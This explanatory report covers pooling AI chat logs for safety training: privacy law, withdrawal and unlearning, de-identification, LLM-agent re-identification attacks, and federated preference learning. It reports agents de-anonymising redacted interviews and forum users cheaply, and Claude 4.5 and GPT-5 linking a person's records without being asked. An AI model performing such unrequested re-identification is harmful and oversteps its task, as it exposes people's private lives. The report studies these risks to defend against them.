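Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may use personal data only for the purpose it gave at collection or for a compatible one. The pharmacy collected the warfarin conversation to answer a customer's question. Using it to correct the pharmacy's own assistant is probably compatible with that purpose. Sending it to other companies is harder to defend, because the conversation is sensitive and the customer knows little about the recipients. The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, but a pool that trains commercial products couldn't safely rely on that exception.

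The pharmacy also needs a legal basis, and so does every company that receives the data. Consent is one. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company proceed without asking if it passes three tests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, applied these tests to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024):

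1. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. Using the data must be necessary, with no less intrusive way of achieving the same thing.
3. People's rights and interests must not outweigh the company's interest.

The requirement that sharing be necessary is a serious obstacle to pooling raw logs. If an engineer can build an equally good test around an invented customer, the pharmacy doesn't need to share a real customer's log.

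The third test depends heavily on what customers expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it. It also cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's very large-scale use of personal data, particularly children's.

Extra safeguards can help a company pass the GDPR's balancing test for legitimate interests. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. ShareLM's 24-hour delay before upload is a short waiting period of this kind. An unconditional opt-out gives people more than the GDPR's right to object, which requires them to cite their particular situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling reasons.

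Health data is one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly, so passing all three tests isn't enough to process it. A further exception must also apply, and for a pharmacy joining a pool the realistic one is explicit consent. A coding tool might therefore contribute ordinary conversations on the basis of legitimate interest, but a hospital would have to ask every patient for consent.

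Members that decide together how and why to use the data become joint controllers. They must agree on who is responsible for what, but a customer can exercise their rights against any member, including one they have never dealt with. If a member is outside the EU, the pharmacy also needs a legal ground for the transfer, such as an EU decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses.

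These duties can extend to the trained model. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data about people in its training set, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. If a model doesn't meet that standard, a deployer that downloads it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the training was unlawful, regulators can impose a fine or order the deletion of part or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, the model. One member's unlawful records could therefore lead to the deletion of a model that the whole pool uses.

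### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and run AI. The EU's two data protection bodies supported the idea in February 2026, provided lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The member states opposed it by April (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), but accepted a version of it on 21 October.

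The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations can start only after that. In early October, Parliament's political groups were still far from agreement, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the new article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". noyb also points out that the article's safeguards already apply to other data processing, so they add little. That criticism seems fair for the right to object,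 which people already have. Regulators and courts would decide whether companies still have to weigh these interests in practice.

Even the new text probably wouldn't help a medical pool. Cornelißen says health data could remain in a training set only if it ended up there incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A pool that selected conversations because they mentioned warfarin would be collecting health data on purpose.

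A separate change in the member states' text could help more. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it, but would count again if that recipient passed it to someone who can. The pharmacy could then share coded records with fewer restrictions, but it would have to be sure that none of the fifty members could recognise a customer.

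### The contrast with American law

A European company needs a legal basis before it uses personal data. An American company can generally use the data unless a law forbids it or doing so would break the company's own promises. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. King and colleagues count 20 states with consumer privacy laws, of which California's is the broadest. California's law doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data, but it lets Californians ask to see, correct or delete their data, limit the use of sensitive details, and opt out of having their data sold.

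The right to opt out of sales of personal data could affect a pool, because California's definition of a sale includes an exchange for something valuable other than money. A deployer that shared conversations in return for a better model might be selling them, and would then have to let users opt out. A pharmacy also has to comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and would usually need a patient's written authorisation to share identifiable records for this purpose. HIPAA might not cover a wellness app, even if it gave the same advice about ibuprofen.

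The Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal data they had misused and the algorithms they built with it, but King and colleagues found no such action against a large developer of language models. In 2024 the Commission also warned that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training. So a deployer that had promised confidentiality couldn't safely join a pool just by editing its privacy notice.

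### One customer withdraws

Suppose the customer who asked about warfarin agreed in March to share the conversation, then withdraws consent in September. The pharmacy deletes the conversation from its live system, but backups may take weeks to expire, and the pharmacy might have to keep a separate copy if the customer was injured and could sue. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier sharing unlawful, but it stops further use that depended on that consent.

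The pharmacy then sends the customer's code to the pool, which searches for it. Deleting the original conversation isn't enough, because engineers may have turned it into a preference pair, thirty test variations and a line in a spreadsheet. The pool can find these only if it recorded which conversation each came from. A test about an invented customer can probably stay, as long as nothing in it identifies the real one.

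If the members worked in a shared workspace, the pool can delete the record once for everyone. If they downloaded copies, the pool has to ask each member to delete the record and confirm the deletion. A contract lets the pool expel a member that refuses, but the pool can't prove that no copy remains on an employee's laptop. If the pool published the file, strangers may also have copies, and the pool can only ask websites to take them down.

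By September, the conversation has also been used to train a reward model and a new version of the assistant. The surest way to remove its influence is to retrain both without it. Retraining after every withdrawal request would cost far too much, so a pool would probably remove withdrawn records in batches before its next scheduled training run. Anthropic similarly promises not to use deleted chats for future training.

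Splitting the data can reduce the retraining needed to delete a record. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the records into groups, training a separate component on each, and retraining only the component that used the deleted record. This works well when deletion requests are rare. But if 30 requests are spread at random across ten groups, each group has only a 4% chance of receiving none, so the trainer would have to redo nearly everything. The method is better suited to removing all of one deployer's data. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active, which would serve the same purpose.

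Other researchers try to make a trained model forget without retraining it from an earlier stage. The results so far are too weak for deployers to promise this to customers. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove some of those facts. None of the standard methods they tested worked well. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept, on average, about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after compression to four bits per parameter. Deployers routinely compress open-weight models this way to run them on cheaper hardware.

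These experiments dealt with facts and passages of text that a tester can ask about. A tester can't check for a single vote among a million in this way, so the pool would struggle to show that the vote's influence had been removed, or that it had ever had any. The greater danger to the customer is that the model has memorised something they typed. The pool can search for that by prompting the model with parts of the conversation, and can filter the model's outputs on its own servers. Neither measure changes the copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded, so the consent form should tell customers in plain words that nobody can undo the release of the weights.

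### Opt-out or opt-in?

Those who favour opt-out for safety work worry about missing rare failures. If a tenth of users opt out, a pool that would have contained ten examples of a dangerous answer still contains about nine. If sharing is off by default and only 5% of users turn it on, the pool contains 0.5 examples on average, and there is a 61% chance that it contains none. Volunteers may also be younger, healthier or more interested in technology than the people most likely to be harmed. Anthropic told users that their chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations, which benefits everyone, including those who don't share.

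King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in. They argue that people rarely change default settings and are unlikely to understand what they are allowing, so a company can infer little about what users want from their failure to opt out. Describing the purpose as "safety" also does little to limit how the data is used. Anthropic announced that the chats would improve coding, analysis and reasoning as well as safety, and once a model has trained on a conversation, nobody can confine its effect to safety.

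The best argument for opt-out sharing is that medicine doesn't always require consent either, since ethics boards waive it for useful, low-risk studies of records. But this argument relies on the board having no stake in the study, and a deployer that sets its own default does have a stake. An opt-out pool would be easier to defend if an independent committee had to approve each use.

Supporters of opt-in also propose to catch rare failures by asking for consent when something goes wrong. After a thumbs-down, the pharmacy could show the customer the messages it wants to share, name the recipients, and let them delete lines first. If customers noticed four of the ten dangerous answers and half of them agreed to share, the pool would get two cases, four times as many as from the 5% who had switched sharing on in advance. But the customers who believed the wrong answer about ibuprofen would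 never click thumbs-down. To find those cases, a pharmacist would have to review a random sample of conversations.

The pharmacy could do that review itself and send the pool only the number of dangerous answers and an invented version of each. An opt-out is reasonable for this work where the law allows it, because no other company reads the customer's words. Sharing the real conversation would let many more people read it, and training on it can't be undone once the weights are released, so the pharmacy should ask the customer first.

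## Can conversation logs be made anonymous?

Deployers can remove names from a conversation, but they usually can't make it anonymous without losing much of its usefulness. De-identification means removing or altering details that could show whom a record is about. It works fairly well on tables, but in a conversation those details are scattered through ordinary sentences, and language models with web search can now piece them together for a few dollars or less. In the largest test on real transcripts, about 3% of people were identified, which would be a lot of people in a large pool.

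### Three early failures

In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in data that contained no names, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*. The data included each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex, which Sweeney matched to a voter list that gave the same details with names. The list had 54,805 voters, and Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, counted 365,000 possible combinations of the three details. If the voters were spread evenly over these combinations, e^(−54,805/365,000), or about 86%, would have a combination no one else on the list shared.

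In the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, Sweeney's group estimated that the three details single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a later census and got 63%. If the data gives the county instead of the ZIP code, the group's estimate falls from 87% to 18%. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that cases like Weld's don't show that de-identification fails in general. This is a fair point for tables, where making a single column less precise can protect most people.

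In August 2006, the internet company AOL published millions of its users' searches for researchers. It had replaced each account name with a number, but the same number appeared beside all of a person's searches. Reporters at The New York Times identified one user, a woman in Georgia, partly from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. No single search would have identified her. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL search histories to an AI agent with web access and confirmed the identities of ten users. They had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten in 40 isn't an estimate of the rate for all AOL users.

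Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) used the public Internet Movie Database to identify some of these subscribers, which revealed their apparent political preferences. The ratings contained no obvious identifiers, but few people rate the same handful of films at around the same time. Someone who knows roughly what a subscriber watched can therefore find that subscriber's record.

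Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a method for matching ratings to a subscriber. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 plain instructions, the records of 1,000 subscribers, and two ratings from one of them, with the stars and dates slightly altered. GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the older method.

### Rules written for tables

The American health law HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification, which the federal health department (HHS) explains in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. One route, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. The organisation must also not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Safe Harbor would have prevented Sweeney's match, because with only the year of birth, the sex and an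 area the size of the whole city, the same voters fall into about 200 combinations, averaging 274 people each.

The other route, Expert Determination, requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA doesn't say how small, but some publishers of clinical trial data do. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a maximum risk of 0.09 for the trial reports they make public. The usual calculation is:

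R = 1 / k

Here k is the number of people who share the same identifying details, so a risk of 0.09 means a group of about 11. If only one patient in a trial is a 47-year-old woman from Portugal, the publisher can change her age to "45–49" and her country to "southern Europe", and keep widening both until she is in a group of 11.

Safe Harbor and the 0.09 limit both work best when someone can list the identifying columns in advance. The HIPAA standard also covers free text, such as a doctor's progress notes, as Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI* explains, but applying it there is much harder. Suppose a pharmacy customer writes that their mother takes warfarin and still teaches the cello in a town of 50,000 people. The pharmacy deletes the name of the town, but the customer also mentions a ferry strike that anyone could look up. If half the town's people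 are women, one in 100 takes warfarin and one in 500 teaches music, the expected number who fit is:

50,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/500 = 0.5

The mother is therefore probably the only person who fits all the details. The multiplication assumes that the details are unrelated, which is rarely quite true. The larger problem is that neither the pharmacy nor anyone else can calculate k, because no table lists how many people both teach the cello and take warfarin.

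### What people reveal without giving a name

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Most of it concerned work, education, habits or mood, which name-removal software isn't designed to find. Explicit statements of age or gender made up less than 2% of the flagged messages.

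The researchers then removed messages in which people described themselves directly, and had an open-weight model guess the country, gender and age of 1,057 donors from the remaining messages. It placed 95% of the Indians in the right country but only 53% of the Pakistanis, whom it often misidentified as American or British. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, partly because it classified people with technical questions as male. It got the age of everyone over 45 wrong. The country results may be somewhat inflated, because the filter looked for statements about things like age, religion and family, and may have left city names in.

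Country and gender shorten the list of candidates, though they don't identify anyone. Chatbots also draw more information out of users than search engines do. A search for "knee pain" contains two words, but as Ko and colleagues point out, an assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the user then explains when, where and during which sport. A good pharmacy assistant would ask how long the mother has taken warfarin and what else she takes, which makes the advice safer but the log more revealing.

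### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their work. It had redacted some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had mentioned a publication. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of the 24 to specific works. Some of these were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

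The scientists had reason to care because some had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that might break a journal's or employer's rules. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then updated the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. If participants did agree, Anthropic had permission to publish. But the interviewer also told people in the general workforce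 group that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them, and someone told this could reasonably have expected more protection than they got. Anthropic hasn't published the full consent process, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it explained the risk.

Other researchers repeated the attack. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and judged that their agent had correctly identified nine and wrongly named two. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested all 1,250 interviews. They repeated the search several times for each promising transcript and kept only the names that recurred, which left 43 matches, or 3.4%. No list of the participants' real names is public, so in all these tests the researchers could check only whether a transcript fitted the person found.

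To measure success properly, Wen and Li also had a model write 822 imaginary interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum. The five best systems named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Two of these systems used open-weight models, so a company's safeguards wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker. Three open-weight models could also identify 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

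### Searching among many people

A larger pool of users offers less protection than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. Their agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1–4 per person. In a related test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to the same people's Hacker News accounts. When they allowed one answer in ten to be wrong, they found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

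People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to identify than people who want to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in these tests also had a match to find, while many of a pharmacy's customers may have left no public trace that fits their conversation. The researchers give a formula for the share of an attacker's answers that are right:

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

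Here π is the share of people who have a match. Of those people, T is the share the attacker identifies correctly, and W is the share the attacker confuses with someone else. Among people with no match, F is the share for whom the attacker gives an answer anyway.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of those people with 90% of its answers correct. That would require F to be about one in a million. They tested 5,000 people who had no match, which is far too few to measure a rate that low. If F were one in 10,000, only about 8% of the answers would be correct, even if W were zero. An attack on a pool of ordinary customers could therefore produce mostly wrong names, which would harm the people wrongly named rather than protect everyone.

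### Matching a conversation to an account

An attacker may not need a name to work out who wrote an anonymous conversation. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that already holds some of a person's conversations and wants to know whether an anonymous one came from the same person. Its benchmark, PromptAnonBench, uses two datasets, WildChat and SWE-Chat, the second of which contains programmers' conversations with AI coding agents. Both datasets had already been through software that removes personal details.

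The researchers matched at least one conversation to the right account for 50–75% of SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of WildChat users. With the same settings, they wrongly matched 10% of people whose accounts weren't in the company's records. Random guessing matched no more than 5% of SWE-Chat users and 1% of WildChat users. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

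These matches lead to an account history, not a legal name, although a company that knows its customers' names could then look up the name. They are also often wrong. Suppose a company has histories for 1,000 of the 11,000 people in a pool. At WildChat's rates, it would correctly match about 100 of them and wrongly match 1,000 of the other 10,000. A stricter threshold would reduce both correct and wrong matches.

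Members of a pool are well placed to recognise people in each other's logs, because the same person may use several members' services. The EU member states' proposal on coded records would require a pharmacy to be sure that no other member would recognise a customer, and it could hardly be sure of that.

Deleting the permanent codes that link each user's conversations would make this harder, but Pham and colleagues could partly regroup conversations by user from the text alone. On a scale where 1 means a perfect grouping, they scored about 0.4–0.6, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines.

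### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Who was in it | What the researchers had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | The publication | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | 33 scientists who discussed past research | The person | 27% |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | All 1,250 professionals | The same person in repeated searches | 3.4% |
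| Wen and Li, imaginary interviews | 822 people with public profiles | The person | Up to 48% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 people who had linked to LinkedIn | The person | 67% |
| Pham and colleagues, SWE-Chat | About 30 programmers with a known history | The account, for at least one conversation | 50–75% |
| Pham and colleagues, WildChat | About 500–1,500 people with a known history | The account, for at least one conversation | Up to 10% |

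Much of the difference comes from who was counted. Li's six scientists are 25% of those who mentioned a publication, but less than 5% of all 125 scientists. Most of the 1,250 professionals weren't scientists, and fewer of them had published anything that matched what they said. Occupation also mattered in the imaginary interviews, where the average system confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many colleagues.

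People are also easier to identify when the logs contain more of their text. SWE-Chat has an average of 27 conversations per user and WildChat has seven, and programmers often return to the same project for weeks. Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's comments across different film forums on Reddit. They matched 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

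None of these tests resembles a pharmacy's log. The closest is probably a small one by Ko and colleagues, who chose 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and masked the names and email addresses. Their agent correctly named one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. A customer who asks one question about ibuprofen is probably much harder to identify than a programmer with months of history, but a customer who describes a rare disease and an unusual job may not be.

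### What rewriting saves and costs

Most publishers of chat data use software that finds and masks names, places and organisations. To test this, Wen and Li took 143 of the imaginary interviews in which at least one of 12 systems had identified the person. After masking, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That figure covers only interviews where identification had already succeeded. In more than a third of all 822 interviews, every system had failed to identify the person even without masking. The software changed only 0.42% of the text and left in descriptions such as a job, a project and the years someone spent on it.

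Replacing personal details with plausible false ones hid people's identities better than masking the details. When Wen and Li did this, the systems' average success at identifying people fell from 75% to 34%. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tried to keep more of the useful content with a method called AURA. It first uses a model with web search to find which details in a transcript could identify the speaker. Other models then write possible replacements for those passages only. AURA selects the version that reveals least and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least useful content.

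The researchers tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that they had linked to a person or a small group. They measured usefulness by how well a reader could still connect facts about the participant with what the participant said about AI. The ranges below cover three attacking models.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
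| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't guess personal details | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last two rows, software replaces the text word by word, and ε limits how much each original word can influence its replacement. A lower ε is stricter. At an ε of 10, nobody was identifiable, but the text had no useful content left.

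AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but it has no mathematical guarantee, and the strongest attacker still identified six or seven of the 53 people. The main results also omit unaltered transcripts, so some people might have gone unidentified even without rewriting. Nobody has trained a model on the rewritten text to test how useful it still is. For safety data, the loss could be small or total depending on which words change. Training doesn't need the mention of a cello, but if the rewriting turns "warfarin" into "a medicine", a model can no longer learn anything about drug interactions from the example.

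Rewriting protects less against the kind of matching that Pham and colleagues studied. They tested one tool that removes identifiers and quirks of style, and another that makes all the writing more formal. Neither reduced matching much, probably because people keep asking about the same subjects. The first tool kept nearly all the content, averaging about 4.8 out of 5. Differentially private rewriting with ε at 100 made the SWE-Chat conversations unintelligible, but the researchers could still match about 40–50% of the users.

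### What a pool could publish

A pool shouldn't publish real conversations, even with the names removed, unless the people in them have agreed to it knowing that someone may recognise them. The same applies to incident reports that describe a real customer. Rewriting lowers the risk, but health records still need that consent, because a one-in-ten chance of exposure is far too high. The risk can also grow after publication. Li points out that some of the scientists had papers under review and would be easier to find once those papers appeared.

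Counts are safe to publish if each covers enough people, and the trial publishers' minimum of about 11 is a sensible starting point. The less dangerous attacks that testers invented can also be published. The most useful public records would be test cases about imaginary customers. Whoever writes one should start from the bare question about warfarin and ibuprofen, which many people might ask, and add new details, rather than change the names in the real conversation.

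Short, general questions could be public too, once a reviewer has read them and the operator has removed the user codes. Before any release, the operator should have several current models try to identify the people in the data. If the models identify anyone, that would be a good reason not to publish, but if they don't, it would show only that those models can't do it yet.

Everything else should be under controlled access, with a contract that forbids re-identification, as Zaman and Garimella also recommend. Even honest researchers could break such a contract by accident if they use AI agents. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small, invented tables with one person in common and asked ordinary business questions. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7% but slightly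 lowered the quality of its work. A pool could build that instruction into its workspace and cut the workspace off from the web, although a model may still recognise someone from its training data.

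## Can deployers train together without handing over raw data?

Deployers can train a shared model while each keeps its conversations on its own machines, and researchers have made this work in small experiments. This keeps the conversations from the pool's operator and the other members, but people who later download the trained model can still try to extract training data from it. Adding noise during training limits that risk, with a modest loss in model quality if only users' votes must stay secret. Protecting users' questions as well is much harder, which is a problem for deployers such as pharmacies, where the questions are the sensitive part of the records.

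### Training a shared judge

In federated learning, a server sends a model to several participants, known as clients. Each client trains its copy briefly on its own data and sends back the new weights. The server averages them and starts another round:

φ = Σ pₘφₘ

Here φₘ are the weights from client m, φ are the new shared weights, and pₘ is client m's share of the influence, with all shares adding up to 1. If each client's share is proportional to its amount of data, the deployer with the most data dominates, as it does when a pool adds up votes.

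Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, applied this to preference data with a method called FedBis. If the pharmacy joined such a scheme, the process would be:

1. The pharmacy collects pairs of responses to its customers' questions and records which response each customer preferred.
2. The server sends the pharmacy a binary selector, a language model that reads a question with two responses and answers "A" or "B".
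3. The pharmacy trains the selector for 30 steps on its own pairs. It shows each pair in both orders, so the selector can't learn to favour whichever response comes first.
4. The server averages the selectors it gets back and sends out the result. It does this 500 times, calling on five or ten clients in each round.
5. The server has the assistant write several responses to questions from its own collection. The finished selector picks the better response in each pair, and the server trains the assistant on these choices with DPO.

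Because of the last step, the assistant never trains on a customer's conversation. It also learns from its own responses, which in earlier experiments was safer than learning from other models' responses.

Wu and colleagues tested FedBis on votes about summaries of Reddit posts, treating each of 53 annotators as a client. Another language model then compared the assistant's summaries with human-written ones. With the smallest selector, FedBis raised Gemma-2B's win rate in these comparisons from 67% to 87%. When the clients instead used DPO to train the assistant directly on their own pairs, its win rate fell to 49%. Llama-2-7B improved from 77% to 90% with FedBis and stayed at 77% with direct training. Wu and colleagues think direct training did badly because the clients' pairs contained text unlike anything the assistant would write.

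A single selector can hide disagreements between clients, so the researchers also designed FedBiscuit, which trains three or five selectors. Every so often, each client tests all the selectors on votes it set aside and reports the results to the server. The server assigns the client to the selector that best predicts its votes, while keeping the groups nearly equal in size. Clients in a group then train their selector together. At the end, the selectors vote on each new pair of responses, which should also make it harder for the assistant to exploit one selector's mistakes.

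Grouping didn't reliably help. The table shows how often Gemma-2B's summaries beat the human-written ones:

| Model used as selector | One selector (FedBis) | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

The annotators had met regularly to agree on standards, so they may have had few real disagreements for the groups to capture. In another test, with 200 clients that were more varied, the researchers compared the models' answers with GPT-4's. The best version of Llama-2-7B won 5.6% of the time with three selectors and 5.3% with one, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.3 points.

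The rule that groups must be nearly equal in size would also work poorly for a real pool. If five medical assistants and 45 coding tools were split into three groups, a group containing all the medical assistants would also contain at least 11 coding tools. Even if that group's selector learned to favor caution, the other two selectors could outvote it.

Separate groups may be unnecessary if each deployer wants its own reward model. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 clients in four equal groups that preferred different styles, such as simple or PhD-level explanations. One shared reward model predicted their choices only 50.4% of the time because the groups' preferences cancelled out. But after each client trained its copy for ten more steps, accuracy reached 93.5%, compared with 91.5% for clients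 that started from a model trained only on their own group. This advantage shrank when two groups had 15 clients each and the other two had five each.

This approach would let the pharmacy benefit from everyone's data and still favour caution. It would also let a deployer whose users dislike refusals train its copy to penalise them, so every copy in the pool would need its own safety test.

The weights that clients send back can also reveal data. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, warn that gradients, embeddings and text written by language models can all leak private records. They consider readable text the greater risk because it can reveal a record word for word, whereas an attacker would have to reconstruct the record from a weight update. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, clients send their weights to the server without noise or encryption.

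Secure aggregation can hide each member's update from the server. Every pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates, so the sum reveals the total but no single member's contribution. The drawback is that the server can't trace a poisoned update to the member that sent it.

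### Whose scores should count?

Members can avoid training a large model themselves by sending the server only scores. The server's model writes responses, each member rates them privately, and the server combines the ratings into one reward for reinforcement learning. Combining them requires choosing how much weight to give each member's rating.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares four rules for combining feedback from separate clients. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and a Pew Research Center survey of 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and religion, with each country as a client. In one task, the model ranked the answers to each question by popularity, and each country scored the ranking against its own people's views. The server then combined the scores by taking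 the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more influence to countries the model has served badly.

The researchers measured fairness with this index:

F = average over all questions of 1 / (1 + c²)

For each question, c is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean, so F is 1 when every country gets the same score. F can stay high despite large gaps. If one country scores 0.8 and another 0.4, c is 0.33 and F is still 0.9. F is also 1 for a model that serves every country equally badly, so the scores themselves matter more than F.

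| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| No scores, only fine-tuning on averaged preferences | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These figures are for the version in which the countries rewarded correct positions in the ranking, with more credit near the top. The adaptive rule had the highest average, but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst country's score, but its results table shows that this is the average. In a second task, where the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer, many of the differences between rules were tiny.

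The same team developed the adaptive rule further in 2026. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running record h of each group's scores and calculate its weight α from that record:

h (new) = 0.8 × h (old) + 0.2 × latest average score

α = e^((1 − h)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h)/0.1)

The sum runs over all groups. If three deployers have records of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the deployer with the lowest record has the most influence on the next round of training. When scores are almost equal, with a fairness index of at least 0.99, the server goes back to a plain average.

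Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three models, using the Pew survey and a second survey that divides Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The table shows the Pew results when the model predicted the share of people who would choose each answer. Each cell gives the average score, then the score for the worst-served country.

| Model | Average rule | Lowest-score rule | APPA |
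|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

APPA's fairness index was above 0.999 for all three models, compared with about 0.97 for the average rule. But on the American survey, the lowest-score rule gave Qwen3-0.6B a higher average than APPA did, 0.823 compared with 0.780.

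The headline claim is that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28%. That figure matches Gemma's result on the ranking task, where the worst country scored 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. But the worst country's score was 0.434 before any training, and fine-tuning on each question's most common answer cut it to 0.329. Most of the 28% therefore comes from APPA recovering losses from fine-tuning that averaging didn't recover.

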